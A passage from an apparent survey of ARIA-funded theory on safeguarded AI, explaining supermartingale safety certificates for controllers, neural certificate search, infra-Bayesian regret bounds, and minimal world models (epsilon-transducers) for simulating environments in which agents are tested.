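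Evidence makes the bounds harder to interpret. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. If the contestant's first pick was right, the host can open either of the other doors, and nobody knows how he chooses. The library calculates that always switching wins with probability exactly 2/3, however he chooses. But suppose the contestant picked door 1 and has seen the host open door 3. If the host would open door 3 with probability q when he has a choice, switching now wins with probability 1/(1 + q). Since q is unknown, the observation has turned a precise probability into a range from 1/2 to 1. The same could happen to a monitor that updates a grid's safety bounds as data come in.

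Tools for probability with unknown choices already existed, and Liell-Cock and Staton describe the algorithms in noDice, by Gürtler and Kaminski, as state of the art. But noDice doesn't name the choices, so programmers can't safely reorder independent lines. The library instead lets teams write components separately, state which unknowns they share, and still get exact bounds for the combined model, but only if the model is finite and has a modest number of unknowns. A grid controller that runs for years meets new disturbances at every step, so listing the combinations is infeasible. Proving that it stays safe requires a certificate that covers all the steps at once.

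## Supermartingale certificates, for proving that a controller stays safe

The barrier certificate proved the battery controller safe at every future step with one line of algebra, but it assumed a hard limit on the disturbance. Many disturbances have no such limit. If large ones are rare but possible, the controller will fail on some runs, and the most anyone can prove is that failure is improbable. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham and Alessandro Abate at Oxford lead the two ARIA projects closest to this problem, and Diptarko Roy has worked with both. Their certificates are supermartingales. This work involves neural networks more than the rest of the theory strand does, but it mostly uses them to find proofs and less often proves that a network is itself safe.

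### A quantity that does not rise on average

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value, given everything so far, is never more than its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a casino, which may rise at times but falls on average because the odds favour the house.

Suppose a gambler who can't borrow arrives with £1 and leaves at once if she ever has £20. Leaving early can't turn a losing game into a winning one, so on average she goes home with at most £1. If she leaves with £20 with probability p, and otherwise has at least nothing, her average is at least 20p. So p is at most 1/20. In general, for a supermartingale V that is never negative,

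P(V ever reaches c) ≤ V(start)/c.

To prove a system safe, one looks for a function of its state that doesn't rise on average as the system runs and is large in every unsafe state. The control theorist Harold Kushner published a rule of this kind in 1965. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) states it for a safe region and a non-negative function V. If V doesn't rise on average inside the region and is at least 1 everywhere outside it, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most the value of V at the starting state.

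For example, let x be the number of open faults in a district of the grid. Each hour x goes up by one with probability 0.4 or down by one with probability 0.6, and the operator loses the district if x reaches 10. Take V(x) = 1.5ˣ. Its average value an hour later is

0.4 × 1.5ˣ⁺¹ + 0.6 × 1.5ˣ⁻¹ = (0.6 + 0.4) × 1.5ˣ = 1.5ˣ,

so V keeps its average exactly. Starting from three faults, the chance of ever reaching ten is at most 1.5³/1.5¹⁰ = 1.5⁻⁷, or about 5.9 per cent. That one line covers every state and every length of run, which no number of simulations could do.

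If the incident ends when x reaches 0, the exact chance is (1.5³ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1), about 4.2 per cent. The bound is a little too high because V still equals 1 on runs that have safely ended. Subtracting 1 from V gives the exact figure.

The certificate depends on the incident ending. Suppose new faults keep arriving, so that at x = 0 the count stays the same with probability 0.6 and rises with probability 0.4. V then averages 1.2 an hour later, up from 1, and the certificate is no longer valid. No other certificate could give a useful bound either, because a district that runs forever under these odds is certain to reach ten faults eventually. We can still bound the risk over a limited period. V rises by at most 0.2 an hour on average, so the chance of losing the district within T hours is at most (3.375 + 0.2T)/57.7, which is 14 per cent for one day.

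### From "never" to "always eventually"

A specification has to state what the system should achieve as well as what it must avoid, because an operator could avoid overloading a line by cutting off every customer. Verification researchers write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Every request is eventually served" becomes "always, if there is a request, then eventually it is served". The omega-regular properties are a slightly larger class, made up of the properties of endless runs that an automaton with finite memory can recognise.

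Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first supermartingale certificate that applies to all omega-regular properties. They translate the property into an automaton that tracks the system, and add the automaton's memory to the system's state. The property can then be expressed as one or more Streett pairs (A, B), where A and B are sets of states. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For the property that every request is eventually answered, A contains the states in which a request is waiting and B contains the states in which none is.

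The certificate for a pair is a non-negative function V that obeys three rules:

- in A but outside B, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount;
- in B, V may rise on average, but only by a limited amount;
- everywhere else, V doesn't rise on average.

One can think of V as a budget. Visits to A cost money and visits to B may bring some in. Since the budget can't go below zero, the probability is zero that a run goes on paying for visits to A for ever without returning to B. (The proof uses a convergence theorem by the statisticians Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund.)

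Suppose a waiting request has a one-in-four chance of being served each minute. Let V be 4 while a request is waiting and 0 otherwise. While one is waiting, V averages 0.75 × 4 = 3 a minute later, so it falls by 1 on average, and it rises by at most 4 when a new request arrives. So every request is eventually served with probability 1. The certificate gives no maximum wait, and none exists, because a request can go unserved for any number of minutes. About one in 300 waits more than 20 minutes.

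Older rules could prove that a system visits B infinitely often, or that it visits A only finitely often, but had trouble when some runs do one and some do the other. In the paper's example, a process starts at 0 and, with equal probability, either counts up through the positive numbers or moves down through the odd negative ones. Every run either visits even numbers infinitely often or stays negative from some point on. Each of these outcomes has probability 1/2, so neither can be proved alone, but the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones certifies that every run does one or the other.

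These certificates could only prove that a property holds with probability 1, a condition most real systems don't meet. Abate and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025 by combining both kinds of certificate. One function bounds the probability of leaving a chosen region, and the others prove that any run staying inside it satisfies the property. The probability of satisfying the property is therefore at least the probability of staying in the region. Certifying the negation of the property in the same way gives an upper bound.

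Abate and colleagues' running example is a gambler who starts with £10 and wins each £1 bet with probability 0.51. The chance of eventual ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or 67.03 per cent. If the region consists of all amounts below £50, the certificate proves a lower bound of 62 per cent on that chance. Raising the limit to £100 gives a bound of 66 per cent, and £200 gives 67.02 per cent. They prove that for any omega-regular property, if the state includes the automaton's memory, some region gives a bound as close to the true probability as one likes. In parallel, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) developed certificates for the same class of properties in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, for systems and controllers described by polynomials.

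Under the 2024 rules, a region may exist without a certificate for what happens inside it. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends money. A gambler bets £1 at a time, on a fair coin while solvent and on a coin slightly biased against him while in debt. The fair coin is certain to take him into debt eventually. Each time he enters debt, he has some fixed chance of never getting out, so with probability 1 he ends up in debt for good. But the average time the fair coin takes to put him in debt is infinite. A 2024 certificate would need a budget that falls by a fixed amount at every solvent step. That budget would have to be infinite, so no such certificate exists, although the property is true.

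The 2026 paper closes the gap by splitting every omega-regular property into simpler tasks, such as proving that a run is certain to enter a given region and bounding the chance that it leaves. The resulting rules are complete: a certificate exists whenever the property holds with probability 1, and when the probability is lower, certificates can prove bounds as close to it as desired. This helps a gatekeeper, which has to reject even a safe system if it has no certificate. The rules are known to be complete only for systems whose states can be listed, such as whole numbers of faults or pounds. Whether they are complete for continuous quantities, such as voltages and temperatures, remains open.

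### Finding the function

Someone still has to find V. In the fault example, the worse guess V(x) = x/10 also falls on average but proves only that the risk is below 30 per cent. To search for better functions, a computer can take a formula with blanks, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and use a solver to fill them in so that the rules hold in every state. The controller can have blanks too, in which case the solver produces the controller and its proof together.

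In their 2024 experiments, Abate and colleagues used linear formulas on 11 small problems, and each took less than 30 seconds. One problem involves an air-conditioned room that starts at 280 kelvin, the same temperature as outside, and gets a random jolt of 0.1 degrees up or down at every step. The target is 295, and the specification requires the temperature to eventually stay between 292 and 298 permanently. The program found a controller with a proof in four seconds. The controller works because, without the jolts, the room would settle at about 294.5, and each step removes about 4 per cent of the remaining distance from that temperature, so jolts of 0.1 can't hold the room more than about 2.4 degrees away from it.

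Another pair of experiments fits the gatekeeper design well. In both, the room has to stay below 310 kelvin and meet a further condition on how often it is hot and cold. Finding a controller, a certificate and a safe region together took 28.6 seconds. When the researchers added a simple override that cools the room whenever it reaches 305 kelvin, and supplied the safe region in advance, the whole run took 4.6 seconds, including only 0.03 seconds in the solver.

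In 2025 Abate and colleagues ran experiments with polynomials rather than neural networks. For the gambler above, their program took 8.6 seconds to prove, using a polynomial of degree 2, that the probability of ruin is at least 38 per cent. A polynomial of degree 5 raised this bound to 62.1 per cent but took 88 seconds. The second problem was to bound the probability that a gambler with £50 reaches £100 before falling below £10. The true probability is 82.8 per cent, and the program took 59 seconds to place it between 80.7 and 88.0 per cent.

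### Propose and check

A neural network has very many adjustable weights, so it can represent functions that a low-degree polynomial can't. But a solver can't find thousands of weights at once. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the alternative, a loop in which a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier checks it. The learner trains a network on sample states, penalising it wherever it violates a condition for a certificate. The verifier then searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

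The loop can be worked through by hand for the fault example. Suppose the learner sees only samples with three to nine faults and proposes V(x) = x²/100. On average x² changes by 1 − 0.4x in an hour, so V falls at every sample. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, where x² rises by 0.6 on average. After adding this state to the samples, the learner might include a linear term and propose (x² + 3x)/130. The change in x² + 3x averages 0.4 − 0.4x, which is never positive when there is at least one fault, and the function equals 1 at ten faults. The check now succeeds, and the risk from three faults is at most 18/130, or 13.8 per cent. The proof is valid but the bound is mediocre, and a sharper one would require a function closer to 1.5ˣ.

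As in Dalrymple's plan for the gatekeeper, a bad guess only wastes time. Giacobbe and Abate had both used this approach before ARIA's programme. In *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert trained networks whose output falls as a computer program runs, which proves that the program eventually stops. The same year, Abate, Giacobbe and others released FOSSIL, a software tool that uses the loop to find Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates.

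The most extensive experiments concern computer chips, where nothing is random. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA helped to fund, uses ranking functions, which must always fall, whereas a supermartingale only has to fall on average. Its example is a buffer that repeatedly fills up with seven packets and empties. A function that counts down to the next time the buffer is full proves that it will always fill again, because a countdown can't go on for ever. A neural network learned such a function, which counts from 14 to 1.

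They tested the method on 194 verification tasks from ten standard chip designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. The method completed 180 tasks, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool, 117 for the academic tool nuXmv and 57 for ABC, another academic tool. The new method completed as many tasks in under eight minutes each as nuXmv did with the full five hours.

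Results for individual designs varied widely around the average. On a display controller, the networks got stuck during training and solved none of the ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved all of them. On a simple serial transmitter, the older tools finished in under a second and the new one took minutes. The loop's retraining step mattered little, because random simulation covered the designs so well that only four tasks needed a counterexample.

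Those tests covered liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues extended the method to safety, so that a network can also represent the set of states that a chip never leaves.

### Reusing what reinforcement learning already computes

For random systems, researchers had used neural networks to learn certificates of particular properties, for example that a program stops, that a system is stable, or that it reaches a goal while avoiding danger. But Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) write in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that no method yet existed for learning supermartingale certificates for omega-regular properties from data. They propose a way to get these certificates from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding it.

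Many such methods estimate a value function, the total reward that the controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a controller earns 1 per step for ever once it reaches its goal, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent. The value is 10 at the goal, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, a function that falls with every step towards the goal. The paper proves that such a subtraction turns the value function of any controller that satisfies the property with probability 1 into a certificate, provided that the reward is suitable and the average time to reach the goal is bounded.

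In a small experiment, a robot moves on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where a step goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, the researchers tested one controller that satisfies it and one that doesn't. The check accepted all the good controllers and rejected all the bad ones, including one that satisfied its specification with probability 0.83. PRISM, an established tool for finite systems, confirmed the results. But the researchers calculated the value functions exactly, by solving linear equations. If a neural network estimated them instead, errors could break the rules in some states, and how to find and repair such errors remains an open question.

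### What limits the scale

| Work | System | Form of certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues, 2024 | Random walks, room temperature | Linear | 11 problems, 0.1 to 29 seconds each |
| Giacobbe and colleagues, 2024 | Chip designs without randomness | Network with 8 and 5 hidden neurons | 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each |
| Abate and colleagues, 2025 | Random walks and similar processes | Mostly polynomials up to degree 5 | 0.7 to 88 seconds per problem |
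| Abate and colleagues, 2026 | Robot on a grid of 400 cells | Exact table of values | 8 specifications, all checked correctly |

The random systems in the table are far smaller than a power grid, and their specifications mostly concern a single number, such as a temperature or a gambler's money. Small examples are normal for demonstrating new proof rules, but these give no evidence about systems with hundreds of variables.

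Checking certificates is the main bottleneck, even though the programme is built on the idea that they are hard to find and easy to check. In *Neural Model Checking*, the solver took longer than the training on 97 per cent of the tasks, and at least ten times longer on 46 per cent. Substituting one state into a small network is quick, but the rules have to hold in all states, and proving this requires a search. A gatekeeper would therefore need the solver's log as well as the network's weights, so that a small trusted program could check the proof step by step without repeating the search. ARIA's original list of certificates included such logs.

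Larger networks make the search harder. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with systems under continuous random noise, notes that one common way of translating a network for a solver produces problems that grow quickly with the network's width and depth. It also rules out the most popular kind of network for such systems, because the average change in V depends on how sharply V curves, and these networks consist of flat pieces with kinks between them. The paper instead trains networks with guaranteed bounds, so that the rules hold throughout a region and not only at the samples.

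The older alternative to a certificate is to divide the state space into cells and check each one, but with ten cells per variable, a system with ten variables has ten billion cells. A certificate doesn't need cells, but it still has to hold across the whole state space. Capucci and Myers's rules for combining Lyapunov functions suggest a way around this by certifying small parts separately, though the rules require slack in the connections between parts.

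Another approach replaces the check of every state with a statistical guarantee. Abate describes work with Luke Rickard and Kostas Margellos that drops the solver and derives such a guarantee from the training samples. In a simpler version, if a finished certificate holds on 1,000 fresh random runs, then with 95 per cent confidence it fails on at most 0.3 per cent of runs. The statistical approach scales much better and needs no formula for the system. But its guarantee is weaker, and closer to the testing that Dalrymple found insufficient, because it covers only runs drawn in the same way as the samples. ARIA listed connecting solvers with such statistical methods among the aims of Abate's project.

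### What the guarantee assumes about the world

The verifier in Abate's loop needs full knowledge of the model, because its formula for the average next value of V depends on how the system moves and how likely each disturbance is. Abate acknowledges in the overview that engineers rarely know a real system this fully. They know some parts exactly and others only up to uncertain parameters, and they know an AI component mainly through its inputs and outputs.

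Even when the algebra is correct, an error in the assumed probabilities can make the certified limit much too low. If faults in the district increase with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, the chance of going from three faults to ten before the incident ends is 12.8 per cent, more than twice the certified limit of 5.9 per cent.

If the operator knows only that the probability is at most 0.45, the certificate can use 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, in place of 1.5. The new V doesn't rise on average for any probability up to 0.45, even if an adversary picks a different one every hour. The bound becomes 24.5 per cent, or 12.8 per cent with the correction for incidents that end. So supermartingales can cover a credal set as well as a single distribution, but the guarantee is weaker.

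Most of these papers also assume that the next state depends only on the present one, under rules that never change. A storm that causes faults in clusters breaks this assumption unless the state includes the weather. People who learn to exploit the controller also break it. Adding such factors to the state repairs the model, but the solvers can handle only a few variables.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about another safeguard, watching the certificate while the system runs. If V keeps rising on average, the world model is wrong. In the district, a true probability of 0.45 rather than 0.40 would make 1.5ˣ grow by about 4 per cent an hour on average, a trend that chance variation easily hides. It takes nearly 400 hourly observations to separate the two probabilities by even two standard errors, and an incident that starts with three faults typically lasts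 about a day, so the operator would need records from many incidents to notice the error.

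## Learning theory and world-model theory in the Kosoy and Rosas projects

A certificate's reliability depends on its world model, and an operator who finds the model is wrong has to learn a better one while the grid keeps running. Two of ARIA's theory projects concern agents that learn. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, led a team that asked what an agent can achieve when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems at the University of Sussex, asked how much a modeller can simplify a simulated world before an AI agent inside it could notice.

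### Hypotheses that leave things open

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. Its predictions eventually become accurate if the true description of the world is on the list, but may never do so otherwise. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that believes it is watching a biased coin, when the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips, the standard formula for estimating a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before a run of 32 tails. The formula makes the same kind of error at the end of every long run.

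Kosoy regards this as the normal situation. An agent can only use hypotheses that it has the computing power to work with, while the world contains the agent itself, the people who deal with it and other AI systems just as complex. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes learn a rule it can't compute. Suppose the agent must learn whether a rule gives the size of a social network's largest group of mutual friends or the size of its largest group of mutual strangers. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell which one the rule gives by asking about a network in which everyone is friends. Another commenter accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and doubted that any learnable list of hypotheses could include an exact description of the universe.

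Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. For each policy, or plan of action, a hypothesis gives a credal set instead of a single distribution, and it is true if the world always stays within that set. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. (The full theory uses slightly richer objects than credal sets. They also record what the agent would have earned in cases it has since ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.)

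Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet on two independent yes-or-no questions, each with even odds. An opponent chooses which question to ask, and the agent can decline or answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents, and accepts. But the agent would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time, so an opponent who can predict its answers can win three times in four. The agent then loses an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the choice of question as unknown allows for this case and declines. The Bayesian could also avoid the loss by assuming a link between its own answers and the question asked. Gelb considers that an odd belief about cause and effect, though it seems sensible when the opponent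 can predict the agent.

### Regret as a safety guarantee

Suppose a grid operator buys backup power each day from supplier A or supplier B. Supplier A delivers with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and B with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change daily in ways that nobody can predict. Choosing B guarantees at least 0.4 deliveries a day on average, and no other choice guarantees as much. An operator who doesn't know these ranges has to learn from experience. Regret measures what the ignorance costs:

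regret after T days = 0.4 × T − (expected number of deliveries).

In general, the 0.4 is replaced by the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. A regret bound limits the total shortfall from that reward, whichever hypothesis on the agent's list is true and whatever that hypothesis allows the environment to do. If the bound is 50√T over T rounds, the average shortfall is at most 0.5 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.05 after a million.

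Such a theorem counts as a safety result because it covers a learning system in surroundings that nobody has fully modelled, including people and other AIs that react to it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, treat alignment as a learning problem, since an AI acting for a user has only partial information about the user's goals and the other agents around it. They also explain why ordinary learning theory has trouble with this problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in that class may fall outside it, so if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

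But a limit on total regret doesn't limit any single mistake. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, a blackout adds at most 1 to total regret, however many people it hurts. Scoring a blackout at −1,000 widens the range of rewards and so loosens the bound. The setting also leaves out irreversible damage, because the guaranteed reward is available in every round, whatever happened before. And the theorem protects people only if the reward measures what they care about.

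### How fast an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved regret bounds for a very general version of this problem. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and in every round the environment may choose any distribution from the set based on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a robot that cooks and cleans. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot touches them, but people's behaviour has to be described by a set of distributions and may change in response to the robot.

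An agent that prepares for the worst case can still do well in a favourable environment. If supplier B delivers three days in four, the hypotheses that it delivers with probability at least 0.4 and at least 0.7 are both true. If the agent's list includes the 0.7 hypothesis and the agent has low regret for every hypothesis on the list, it will end up averaging about 0.7 or more.

Whether an agent can learn depends on how much it can lose while finding out almost nothing. Appel and Kosoy measure this with the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. It is computed over the hypotheses that could produce behaviour within an error ε of the agent's current estimate of the environment, and it is small if some way of acting earns almost as much as any of them guarantees. Hypotheses further from the estimate matter less, because if one of them is true, the agent's experience will soon contradict the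 estimate. Regret over T rounds is at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus a term for estimation error, with ε shrinking roughly like 1/√T. Regret therefore grows like √T if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, and like T to the power 3/4 if it shrinks like √ε. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T raised to a power less than 1.

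The algorithm makes its estimates by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With a million hypotheses, this limits the total squared error to about 19 over any number of rounds, with 99 per cent confidence. An extra bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without it, the market could keep predicting a reward of 0.9 for an action whose true reward is 0.8, because the prediction would never conflict with a true hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7.

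For agents that move through a finite set of states in repeated episodes, the new bound grows like √T, where T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew like T to the power 2/3. Ignoring the other factors, the new bound is 1,000 over a million episodes, and the earlier one is 10,000. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so the result shows what an agent could learn with unlimited computing power.

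Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which a few unknown linear equations link each action to its possible average outcomes. The learner uses an ellipsoid to record the average outcomes it believes each action can have. It picks the action whose worst recorded outcome is best, repeats it and averages the results. If the average fits the record, the reward was about as good as expected. Otherwise the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so there are only about log T of them in T rounds. With blocks of n repetitions, the blocks that lead to enlargements add about n to the regret in total, and random error adds about T/√n. The best choice of n gives a regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to about √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, by ending a block as soon as the evidence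 against the record is strong enough.

This learner starts by assuming that the environment can do very little, and adds possibilities as it observes them. It therefore learns that an action can go badly by taking it. That may be acceptable for a battery controller in a simulator, but much less so on a live grid.

Small changes to the problem also make it intractable. In the efficient case, the possible outcomes form a ball. If they form a simplex instead, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that most researchers think have none. This is inconvenient because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

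### Predictions with more than one answer

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied a simpler task, in which the agent only predicts. In each round, the learner sees a situation x, names a set α of possible outcomes and then sees the actual outcome y. The true hypothesis h also gives a set of outcomes for each situation, and the prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

Suppose a battery can charge, idle or discharge, but can't discharge when empty. For an empty battery, h(x) is {charge, idle}. If the battery idles, the predictions "charge or idle" and "idle" are both correct, while "charge" is overconfident. "Charge, idle or discharge" is underconfident because it includes discharging, which the rule excludes. The learner can't detect underconfidence directly, since the actual outcome was among those it predicted.

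Kosoy proves that when the list of outcomes is finite, the best learner's number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N (up to logarithmic factors) or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses. Classical theory, in which each question has one answer, has only the first and last cases. For example, a class of n hypotheses leads to at most n − 1 mistakes, while a learner that considers every conceivable rule possible can be wrong in every round.

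An example based on one of Kosoy's shows where √N comes from. One switch out of infinitely many is stuck on, and any other may be on or off at any time. In each round, the learner predicts the position of a given switch. Over 10,000 rounds, it can predict "on" for a switch it has seen on at least 100 times and never off, and "on or off" otherwise. The stuck switch causes at most 100 underconfident mistakes. Any other switch causes at most one overconfident mistake, and only after it has come up in 100 rounds, so there are at most 100 of these mistakes. The total is at most 200, and Kosoy's theorem implies that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 100.

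The theorem assumes that the true rule is among the hypotheses and has no random exceptions. Kosoy reports that the usual methods for dropping the first assumption don't seem to work here. One suggested application is computer code, where the characters "2=" at the start of a Python file must be followed by another "=". This is the application closest to language models, but the theorem doesn't cover those models, which produce probabilities instead of sets.

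### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, who work outside the programme, have built a small infra-Bayesian agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes tests of the agent on simple choices, including one between two options with probabilities like those of the suppliers above. In a harder test, one option paid off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but in "risky" worlds the better option occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not put a probability on being in a risky world. The researchers measured regret against an agent that knew everything about the world.

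| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian agent's assumed share | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With the badly wrong assumption, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. But in mostly safe worlds, caution made the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The title's claim therefore holds only for the worst case, as the researchers acknowledge. Their agent also handles only a few hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, and how to combine the method with neural networks remains an open question.

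No one has shown that a current AI model satisfies a regret bound of this kind. Kosoy's results are better understood as groundwork for learning algorithms that someone might design later. There is little public evidence that other teams in the programme built on them before ARIA closed the project. Kosoy and Pathak still credit ARIA's support and cite an introduction to imprecise beliefs that Dalrymple posted in July 2026.

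### The smallest world an agent can't tell from the full one

Rosas's project starts from the simulated worlds in which developers might test an agent before release. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, point out that a simulation of a robot's surroundings could in principle include the quantum physics of the whole planet, although the robot would never notice most of it. Their title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which can't tell it has no body because a computer sends it convincing signals. An agent interacts with the world only through its interface, which is the probabilities of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions. If two world models generate the same interface, no agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart from the inside.

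Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics, finds small models by grouping pasts according to the futures they lead to. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Rosas and colleagues use a version that includes the agent's actions. Suppose an agent tells a generator each hour to run or rest. When told to run, the generator delivers power unless it has already run for two hours in a row, in which case it cuts out for an hour to cool. A realistic simulation might track the temperature of every part, but the only fact about the past that matters to the agent is whether the generator has just run for zero, one or two hours, so three states are enough.

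This grouping produces the ε-transducer, so called because it turns actions into outcomes. Rosas and colleagues prove that any world model whose state contains only information from the past can be reduced to it by merging states that behave alike. The ε-transducer is therefore the unique smallest such model, and it marks the limit of what an agent could learn through a given interface.

### What the smaller models give up

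The ε-transducer is small only compared with other models that an agent could keep up to date from its own experience. Suppose a relay is either sound, and trips in 10 per cent of tests, or worn, and trips in 30 per cent. A simulator needs two states. An agent that sees only the test results has a different degree of belief that the relay is worn for practically every tally of those results, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states. The two-state model is better for simulating the relay with little computation, but studying what the agent could know requires the ε-transducer.

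A model that allows negative probabilities can sometimes be smaller than any ordinary simulation. For example, suppose an agent can set two switches and then read one of them, and reading either switch turns both off. An ordinary model needs four states, one for each setting. But the predictions for "both on" equal those for "only the first on", plus those for "only the second on", minus those for "both off". The chance of finding the first switch on is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the chance for the second is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Three states are therefore enough if one of them may have a probability of −1. With ten such switches, the number of states falls from 1,024 to 11.

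Rosas and colleagues show that practical algorithms can always reduce a finite model to the smallest possible size if negative probabilities are allowed. The reduced model still gives correct probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can simulate its hidden states step by step or interpret them, because nothing can be in a state with probability −1. Without negative probabilities, merging equivalent states may not produce the smallest ordinary model, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding it.

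Investigators may also want to run a model backwards, for example to trace a blackout back to the point at which it became likely. This works only if the state just reached and the action just taken contain everything that the agent's actions reveal about the previous state. Many models don't meet this condition. Investigators can still use the record of actions and outcomes to calculate how likely each starting state was, but these probabilities may not be enough to reproduce the interface.

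### Use for present systems and by other teams

These theorems assume nothing about how the agent works, so they apply to an agent built on a language model as well as to a simple robot. But a modeller needs a correct description of how the world responds to every sequence of actions, and nobody has one for an agent that browses the internet. Without one, an agent that can't tell the small simulation from the large one may still be able to tell both from reality.

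The choice of outcomes also affects safety. The smallest model leaves out whatever never reaches the agent, which could include a blackout in a town whose meters it can't read. To test for such harm, the modeller has to add it to the list of outcomes, which can make the model larger. The reduction is exact for any property that can be stated using the listed actions and outcomes, so it could help the certificate methods, which struggle when a system has many states. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate reductions to later work, although the project, as ARIA describes it, is meant to produce a theory of "leaky" abstractions that would trade accuracy for efficiency. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) explores another way to save computation, by splitting a transducer into parts.

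The project connects more closely to present models through interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers led by Adam Shai had found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates their data. Rosas and colleagues say the ε-transducer generalises that structure to agents that act. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses transducers to study how transformers represent agents that interact. This research helps explain what a trained network has learned, but it doesn't bound the probability that the network will do harm.

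Rosas had more visible contact with the other teams than Kosoy did. *AI in a vat* notes that the ε-transducer's states match the "instrumental states" Kosoy described in 2019, and thanks Kosoy and Capucci for discussions. It also cites work on similar machines by Bonchi, who leads the Pisa project, and two members of Staton's team. Baltieri wrote a separate paper with Capucci on a Bayesian interpretation of the internal model principle, a control-theory idea about when a controller must contain a model of its surroundings. The reductions closely resemble the maps between systems in Libkind and Myers's theory, which also require the simple model to match the detailed one exactly.

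## CatColab and the software built on the theory

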